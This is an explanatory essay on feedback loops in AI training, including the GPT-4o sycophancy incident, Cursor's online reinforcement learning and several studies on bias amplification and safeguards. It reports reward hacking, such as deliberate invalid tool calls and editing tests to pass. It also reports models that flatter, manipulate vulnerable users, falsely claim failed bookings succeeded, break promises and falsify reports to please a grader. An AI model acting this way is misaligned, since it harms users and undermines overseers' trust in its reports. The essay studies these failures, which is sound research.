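Ordinary users' input may not always dilute hostile input so well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents could plant a behaviour about equally well in models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

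### How a reaction becomes a reward

Most users are trying in good faith to get something done, and their reactions contain information about whether the model helped. A simple example is Cursor Tab, a feature of Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it and keeps typing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn this into a score. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

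0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training therefore favours a model that shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

Reinforcement learning relies on random variation in the model's output. The software records which suggestions earned points, and training makes similar ones more likely. After each adjustment the developers need new data, because reactions to the old version are weak evidence of how people will respond to the new one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting those data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions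 as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

A chatbot's developer can train it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or on what people type next, so that an annoyed follow-up message counts against the answer before it. These signals measure approval, which is easier to record than benefit. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why the two can differ. People like answers that support what they already think, they cannot see everything the software did, and some may rate dishonestly to steer the model. They also react within minutes, while the harm may take months to appear. A programmer might accept a suggestion with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, long after the reward for it has altered the model's weights.

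Developers usually combine user approval with other signals, and the balance between them can matter more than any one of them. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poor business plan. Careful graders give a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the graders' scores count for 80% of the reward and the users' for the rest, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the graders' share drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though everyone's ratings are the same. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever the graders' share is below two-thirds.

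### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI suspects that a shift of this kind made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, received five major updates in its first year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined the successful ones into a single model.

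The April 2025 update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and other areas, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

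Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

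OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

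OpenAI knew from its own records what it had changed, which tests it had run and why it had launched, but it was much less certain why the model had become sycophantic. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. Memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It could have checked the role of the ratings by training the same update without them and comparing the two models, but its account describes no such experiment.

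The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the resulting article, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it anyway. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, so the rollback did not fix the underlying tendency.

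On either account, the A/B test could not detect the problem, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had already rewarded answers that users liked. Flattery raises both scores, much as Khritankov's house-price model did well on test data that its own estimates had shaped. Only the expert testers, who applied a different standard, gave any warning.

The incident covers a single training round, so it cannot show whether the sycophancy would have kept growing. It easily might have, because if the update had stayed in place, people who enjoyed the flattery would have kept rating it highly, and people who disliked it might have left and stopped giving ratings.

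### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's larger model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson and colleagues train it partly on live use because, they argue, a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. In each cycle, their software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before it replaces the old one. These include CursorBench, which, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), uses tasks from the company's own engineers. Each cycle takes five hours, so nine or ten would fit into the two days that OpenAI spent watching its update.

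In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner.

The same training produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. If a success earns one point, a failure loses one, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, an attempt with valid calls scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores nothing. Training on failed attempts made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, and nothing discouraged invalid ones. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate.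 They fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so code it did not write could not lower its score. Programmers do want a question when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilised.

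Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between a user's reaction and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a flaw in the training system.

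This is a reasonable argument for failures that a programmer notices quickly. Code that crashes is bad however politely the model presents it, so programmers have a stable signal that people asking for personal advice often lack. The argument is weaker for less visible failures. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of their examples raising it did not improve the model. They also don't credit users with exposing either hack. Monitoring caught the second one, and monitoring works in simulations too. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor's researchers saw the model start to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. They could add rewards to discourage such habits without waiting for a user to complain.

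All of this also comes from the company itself, which reports neither the number of users in the A/B tests nor the margin of error. Two of the three improvements are in reactions much like those that Composer trains on, so they have some of the weakness of OpenAI's test. The signal may improve as tasks get longer. Composer now receives most reactions within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect that people will increasingly return after several hours to judge finished work.

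### Models that learned to manipulate users

Unlike the two companies, Williams and colleagues set out to discover how bad this kind of training could get. They used simulated users because experiments on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by a second language model, which also supplied the ratings for training.

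The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Apparent success, since users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
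| Advice | A pleasant experience soon after a harmful choice, such as trying cigarettes | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the choice |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion weights, developed it too.

Most people seeking help would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment so that only some users rewarded this, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. A model that treats everyone alike will disappoint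 one of the two groups, so a model that can tell them apart scores highest.

Such a model is hard to detect. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no susceptible users, and would usually see only one to three. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often stayed the same even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and in the 2% version of the therapy experiment, the model scored no differently from the original.

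Written reasoning was not much help either. When the researchers had one of the therapy models reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

Two countermeasures worked less well than the researchers had hoped. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy model still encouraged harmful wishes, though it looked safer on the standard tests. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead discouraged people from travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

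How far this applies to real products depends on how well the simulated users resemble real ones. The researchers built the weaknesses into those users, so the experiments cannot show how common such weaknesses are in real people, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The conversations were also very short, with one or two answers from the model. But the effect requires only a small minority of vulnerable users, and 2% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been ten million people. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar but milder effects with real human evaluators. In that study, models learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

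Ratings from users may also be riskier than ratings from paid annotators because a user's messages reveal which tricks will work on that user. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### When training favours the score itself

A model that games one reward may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned a general tendency to do whatever gets rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the reward favours what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training.

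Two copies of the same model were each trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information. If each copy then does what its own grader rewards, the behaviour depends on what the model has learned about the reward.

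The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training, so they were not the version OpenAI released. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only with that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
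|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report. The same trend appeared in 14 tests of harmless coding choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions were more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preferences when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an imaginary European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of these other sources, the results changed much less over training, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

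Training that rewards cheating seems to make models more likely to follow what they believe the grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one question of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was smaller, from 2 points to 15.

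This study used automated graders, so its results apply only indirectly to training on users' reactions. They do suggest that a model may treat people well because doing so scores well. If so, a developer who changes the mix of rewards, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could alter much more than the behaviour the new signal was supposed to improve.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no effect, it would be hard to know whether the model or the documents were responsible. They checked the method on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly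 favoured the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers think this model had not learned its role well. If they are wrong, the method may overstate how readily a model favours its grader over its users, though a constant overstatement would not explain why the gap widened during training.

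## How do errors travel from a model to its users and back?

A thumbs-up shows a developer what one person liked. People can also spread a model's errors without rating anything, by believing them and then writing, labelling data and making decisions based on them. Researchers have tested how a model picks up a bias from people and how other people pick it up from the model. They have barely tested what happens when those people's work is used to train the next model, so the evidence for that part of the loop is mostly mathematical.

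### Sad faces, moving dots and financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, with 1,401 participants in all. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. The network classified 65% of 300 new groups as more sad, although these were also evenly split.

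Another 50 people then did the task alone and showed no overall bias. Next, they did 300 trials with the network, in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 51% in the first 50 trials to 61% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying it.

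The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements it learned from were unreliable, with only 63% of them correct. When labels are that noisy, a network can raise its score by favouring the more common answer, like the photo-tagging model that labelled every female health worker a nurse. Glickman and Sharot checked this with artificial labels. When they switched 3% of correct labels to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight bias towards "more sad", the network labelled every group "more sad".

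The researchers replaced the network with participants who had studied the first group's answers, to test whether people would have the same effect on one another. They also misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" from the first block to the last | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 10.7 points | 33% |
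| Network | Another person | 4.8 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 5.6 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | No significant rise | 11% |

The network's stronger bias and the label "AI" therefore both contributed.

The bias grew from 3 points in the first group to 11 in the last block of the final group. Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on the people the first one had biased, so we don't know whether the apparent loop gain of almost four would hold on a second trip. The effect could easily be weaker, because people can still see the faces, which gives them a stable signal, and the participants who worked alone lost most of their initial bias with practice.

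A second experiment shows that accuracy can spread in the same way. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were heading right, with help from simple programs. One program overstated the figure by 25 points on average. After 30 trials with it, participants' own overestimate had risen from 0.6 points to 2.7. In a follow-up, 50 people used only that program, for longer, and their overestimate reached 5 points. An accurate program cut participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about the same size.

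The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it generated an image of a white man 85% of the time. Participants looked at six photographs of people of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before briefly viewing the generated images and 38% of the time afterward. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

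Other experiments support these findings. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated AI bias amplified gender stereotypes in several samples of English-speaking adults. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute in which participants kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. The task was a simulated medical diagnosis, which participants could do well without help.

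### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that repeating this loop many times could leave a whole population confident in a false belief that new evidence can hardly change. They attribute this to double counting. Suppose a user guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long and tells a chatbot so, and the developer trains the next version on that conversation. When the new version gives the same length, the user takes it as independent confirmation, even though the model learned it from the user's guess.

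In their mathematical model, n users and one AI estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's answer, and the AI combines the beliefs of all the users. Let x be the weight the AI gives each user's belief and y the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means full trust. Confidence that goes from the users to the AI and back is multiplied by

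n × x × y

If this is above one, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add a fixed amount of evidence each round. The measurements soon stop mattering, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 users, this happens whenever x and y are both above 0.1.

That condition seems easy to meet because it assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence as if they were independent witnesses. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, x would be 1/100, the product would equal y, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The wrong value may also be close to the right one, because it is an average of everyone's measurements, weighted toward the earliest.

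The researchers then simulated the process with 100 agents, each run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model whose only information was a summary of the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion.

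The agents in the lock-in simulation may be poor stand-ins for people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments and then reconsidered their views. None of the models reproduced people's changes of mind when it started from opinions it had generated. The simulation's agents started from real opinions, but after the first round they were revising opinions they had generated.

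The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied they were. Over the year, the variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

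They also looked at the three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. On their main measure, the trend in variety bent downwards each time. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

The researchers call this early evidence and write that they are not certain why the drops occurred. The lock-in explanation requires that the new versions learned from users whom older versions had influenced, but the researchers could not check this because they had no access to OpenAI's training data. The drops may also have occurred because people write differently to a different model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that WildChat users changed their wording when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a larger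 switch than the ones Qiu and colleagues studied.

The closest thing to a replication, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), found mixed results. It counted how many kinds of task people brought to a chatbot. In WildChat, light and moderate users tried more kinds over time, while heavy users showed no significant change. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot tried fewer kinds over time. This does not directly test the hypothesis, because someone's political opinions can narrow even as they bring more varied tasks to a chatbot.

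Groups that include people may also resist losing variety better than groups of models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance of creativity and variety. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that no one has studied the complete loop, in which people's work becomes more alike and is then used to train the next model.

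### Accepting the default answer

People's work can become more alike even if nobody comes to believe anything false. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who know exactly what they want, such as a cover letter in a certain style, but have to spend time explaining it to an AI. Without instructions, the AI produces what the average person would like. People with common tastes accept this default because explaining isn't worth the effort. People with less common tastes explain more and get something closer to what they wanted. Those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. The results are therefore furthest from the preferences of people in the middle, whose tastes are uncommon but not unusual enough for them to go without AI.

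If the developer then trains the next version on what people produced, that version starts with a narrower picture of what people want. A simpler model than the published one shows the effect. Suppose people's tastes have a variance of 100, everyone uses the AI, and everyone's instructions are equally vague, with an error variance of N. If the training data suggest that tastes have a variance of V, the AI's best guess goes only V/(V + N) of the way from the average to what the instructions seem to ask for. The variance of the results, which becomes the V for the next round, is

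V(next) = [V/(V + N)]² × (100 + N)

With fairly clear instructions (N = 25), the variance falls from 100 to 80, then 73, and settles at about 65. With vaguer ones (N = 50), it falls to 67, 49, 37, 27 and 18, and is almost zero by the tenth round. The tipping point between these outcomes is N = 33. People's tastes stay the same in both cases, but the AI responds less and less to unusual requests.

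In the published model, people choose how much to explain to the AI, so the outcome depends on the users with the most unusual tastes. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, all results become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, they never become completely identical, although their variance may approach zero. If people can opt out, some variety always survives. In Castro and colleagues' simulations, this variety rises and falls in cycles. When the AI becomes too uniform, the users with the most unusual tastes stop using it, and the work they produce on their own makes the next version's training data more varied.

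This loss of variety would occur even with a perfectly trained AI because, unlike the shrinking bell curve, it does not come from sampling error. The model covers only tasks where the AI's work is acceptable and people differ in taste, so it does not explain how a false claim spreads. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help made short stories more creative but also more similar. The result supports the model's first round, but the later rounds are still a prediction.

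### Fast or slow, global or local

Frequent retraining can correct an AI's mistakes sooner, but it also sends its influence back into its training data sooner. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this trade-off in a population where each person starts with one imperfect clue about some fact and never gets another. In each round, people average the beliefs of those they listen to and mix in the AI's latest answer. The AI's answer changes according to

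next answer = k × last answer + (1 − k) × weighted average of people's beliefs

A low k means fast updating. Everyone eventually agrees, and the best answer they could agree on is the simple average of all the original clues.

Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group. The majority supplies 67% of the clues, so it should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. Without AI it gets 76%, because its members have more connections. The next table applies the paper's formula to this example, with everyone giving the AI's answer a weight of 30%.

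| Share of the AI's training weight on the majority | Majority's influence with a fast AI (k = 0.1) | Majority's influence with a slow AI (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 46% |
| 67% | 71% | 68% |
| 90% | 83% | 88% |

When the training data match the population, the AI improves on the 76% whether it updates quickly or slowly, and the slow AI comes closer to the ideal. Its answer still consists largely of what people thought before they influenced one another, which makes it a kind of stable signal. But slow updating preserves a badly chosen mix of training data just as well, so it makes the result worse in the other two rows.

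The paper's main theorem applies to developers who do not know how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. If k is above a critical value, some range of training weights beats having no AI in every case they consider possible. Below that value, updating is too fast for any such range to exist, so no setting is safe everywhere, though many may work well in a particular society.

The range of cases is very wide, with each group's reliance on AI running from almost none to almost total. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range must also include societies where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Acemoglu and colleagues say that they chose these limits on segregation to simplify the analysis and that the result may not need them. Slow updating also does no harm in this model because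 no new evidence arrives. In a changing world, a slow AI would keep repeating outdated facts.

The paper then compares a single global AI with local ones. For example, doctors may have first-hand clues about a disease, and farmers about soil. Each local AI covers one topic and learns only from the group that knows about it. The paper proves that, on both topics, these local AIs are better than having no AI, however fast they update. The global AI must use the same training weights for both topics, so giving doctors more weight improves its answers about the disease but worsens those about soil. It does worse than the local AIs on at least one topic.

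Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the local systems' designer already knows who is well informed, and that the global AI cannot give doctors more weight on medical questions only. A large language model may be able to do that, since it can learn that medical journals are a better guide to disease than farming forums. The result is a stronger argument for learning each topic from informed people than for building many separate systems.

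### When would errors keep growing?

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, beliefs always settle, even if they settle in the wrong place. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors would instead grow from round to round. They follow the average error in society, E, and the error in the AI's output, Q:

E(next) = mE + bQ

Q(next) = gQ + (1 − g)E

The second equation describes retraining, with a share g of old data and the rest from society. In the first, m is the share of society's error that survives through people talking to one another, and b is the share of the AI's error that reaches them. In simplified notation,

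m = a(1 − v)(1 − s)

b = (1 − v)s(1 − f)

Amplification, a, is the factor by which reposting, ranking and repetition multiply an error as people pass it on. Verification, v, is the share of errors that people catch or forget each round. The AI supplies a share s of people's information, and a filter removes a share f of the AI's errors before anyone sees them.

Errors die out if m + b is below 1. If society's error E and the AI's error Q both start at 1, then after one round Q is still 1, because it is an average of two equal numbers, while E is m + b. If m + b is less than 1, society's error is now below the AI's and lowers the AI's error in the next round. The share of old data affects how quickly errors die out, but not whether they do.

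With an amplification of 1.3, a verification rate of 0.1 and an AI share of 0.2, m is 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.936. Without a filter, b is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the sum is 1.116 and errors grow. If half of the training data are old, they grow by about 9% a round. To bring the sum down to one, the filter must reduce b to 0.064, which means removing 1 − 0.064/0.18, or about 64%, of the AI's errors.

With the same numbers, the system is less stable without AI, so this result doesn't show that AI destabilises what a society knows. When s is zero, m is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, so talk among people alone makes errors grow by 17% a round. In this case, increasing the AI's share makes the system easier to stabilise.

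| AI's share of people's information | Share of AI errors the filter must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | Errors grow even if it removes all of them |
| 15% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 70% | None |

Bos and Bosi conclude the opposite, that heavier use of AI requires stronger filtering, but only for societies where errors would die out without AI, meaning that a(1 − v) is below one. But under their formula, such societies never need a filter. Without one, m + b is a weighted average of a(1 − v), the factor for talk among people, and 1 − v, the factor for information from the AI. If both are below one, so is their average. With a at 1 and v at 0.1, for instance, the required filtering is −56% when the AI's share is 20% and −14% when it is 80%. The requirement does rise with the AI's share, as they state, but a negative value means that no filter is needed.

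In these equations, the AI dampens errors because its output replaces conversation, which amplifies them, and because retraining adds no new errors. Neither assumption is safe, because people also repost AI-written text, and the networks in Glickman and Sharot's experiment made a bias much larger than it was in their training data.

A larger AI share can also increase society's error without making it grow forever. Bos and Bosi consider an AI whose error stays constant through retraining. Society's error then settles at b/(1 − m) times the AI's. With a = 1, v = 0.1 and no filter, that is 64% of the AI's error when the AI supplies a fifth of people's information, and 82% when it supplies half.

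The paper's equations do not support its conclusion that fact-checking by users is insufficient once errors have entered the training data. In the example that needed a 64% filter, users could stabilise the system without a filter by catching just over 19% of errors in each round instead of 10%.

But people may check less as they rely on AI more, just as they may put less effort into learning. Bos and Bosi extend the model to include this, making checking less worthwhile as AI-generated information becomes more common or less accurate. In the example, raising the AI's share from 20% to 30% lowers the filtering needed from 64% to 33% if people check as much as before, but raises it to 70% if they stop checking. A society with an amplification of 1.05 would be stable if people caught a tenth of all errors, but unstable if they caught none. Bos and Bosi do not estimate amplification or verification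 for any real population, so nobody can yet use the model to tell whether a real society is stable.

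## Which safeguards work for systems that keep learning?

Developers can guard against errors without knowing exactly how fast they spread. The table pairs the safeguards of older technologies with their closest modern counterparts and shows the route from output back to input that each covers.

| Older safeguard | Nearest counterpart | Route it covers | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
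| Codes showing how a protein got its label | Records of origin, watermarks, detectors | Model output in training data | Good for spotting unaltered text, little on errors over many rounds |
| Laboratory measurements | Reserves of human data | Model output in training data | Good against model collapse, mixed against bias |
| Curators who check labels | Verification of synthetic data | Model output in training data | Good in theory and small experiments, if the verifier is accurate |
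| Measurement independent of the product | Fixed tests and frozen older models | All four, in part | Good until the test starts to guide training |
| Control groups in drug trials | Cases the model does not influence | Decisions | Strong method, few published results |
| Staged release and recall | Limited release and rollback | Ratings and decisions | Good for sudden faults, weak for slow ones |
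| Boiler codes and drug approval | EU AI Act, FDA change plans | Mainly decisions | No results on outcomes yet |
| Reports of accidents and near misses | AI incident reporting | Any, once someone notices harm | Weak so far |
| Outside investigators | Assessors inside AI companies | Any that the assessors examine | A few early reports |
| Several suppliers | Comparing developers' models | Model output, people's beliefs | Weak, since models learn from one another |
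| Liability | Claims over products that learn | Any, after harm | None yet |

### Records of origin, watermarks and detectors

Synthetic text is easiest to keep out of a training set when it comes with a record of who or what made it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching such records to images, videos and documents, with a digital signature that reveals later changes. The records are easy to make, but many websites remove them on upload, and copying and pasting text loses them, so a page without a record could have been written by a person or a model.

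A watermark survives copying because it lies in the choice of words. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), software uses each token to divide the vocabulary for the next one at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the model favour green. A human writer, who doesn't know the division, picks green about half the time. For a passage of T tokens, G of them green, the detector calculates

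z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 150 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 7. Only about one in 30,000 human-written passages has a z above 4, so 4 is a safe threshold. But if an editor replaces half of the tokens, the green count falls to about 125 and z to about 3.5, so the detector misses the passage.

Watermarks can also reveal a feedback loop after the fact. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, even if only 5% of its training text carried it. A developer could use these traces to check whether its own output had entered a training set. It could detect other companies' output only if they shared their keys, and anyone running an open model can switch the watermark off.

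Detectors need no cooperation from whoever generated the text, but they make more mistakes. OpenAI's detector, released in early 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within months. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. Later detectors are much better, and Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial one had error rates close to zero on longer passages.

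Even an imperfect detector can lower the loop gain a lot. Suppose it catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly removes 2% of human ones. In a collection that is 24% machine-written, filtering reduces that share to about 3%. Of the forty-one pages on the Tarrow pear, forty repeat the chatbot's mistake. Filtering leaves about four of those and, most likely, the correct one. The machine-written share is still 80%, but the error now halves in about three rounds instead of 28.

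The detector could remove the correct page, leaving nothing on the subject to contradict the mistake. This is more likely than not if the page's author writes English as a second language and the detector resembles those of 2023. Such a filter can also start a sampling loop, in which the next model learns less from a whole group of writers.

### Reserves of human data

Developers can avoid having to detect model-written text by keeping text from before late 2022, when language models had written hardly any web pages. Keeping real data in the training set is the best-tested protection against model collapse, though it preserves any bias the data already had. An old archive also lacks information about later events.

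Commissioning new human work costs money and does not guarantee that a human did it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Reserves of recent writing also do not protect against errors that spread through people.

### Checking synthetic data before training

Developers can check each synthetic example before using it. The checker, usually called a verifier, may be a person, a program or a stronger model.

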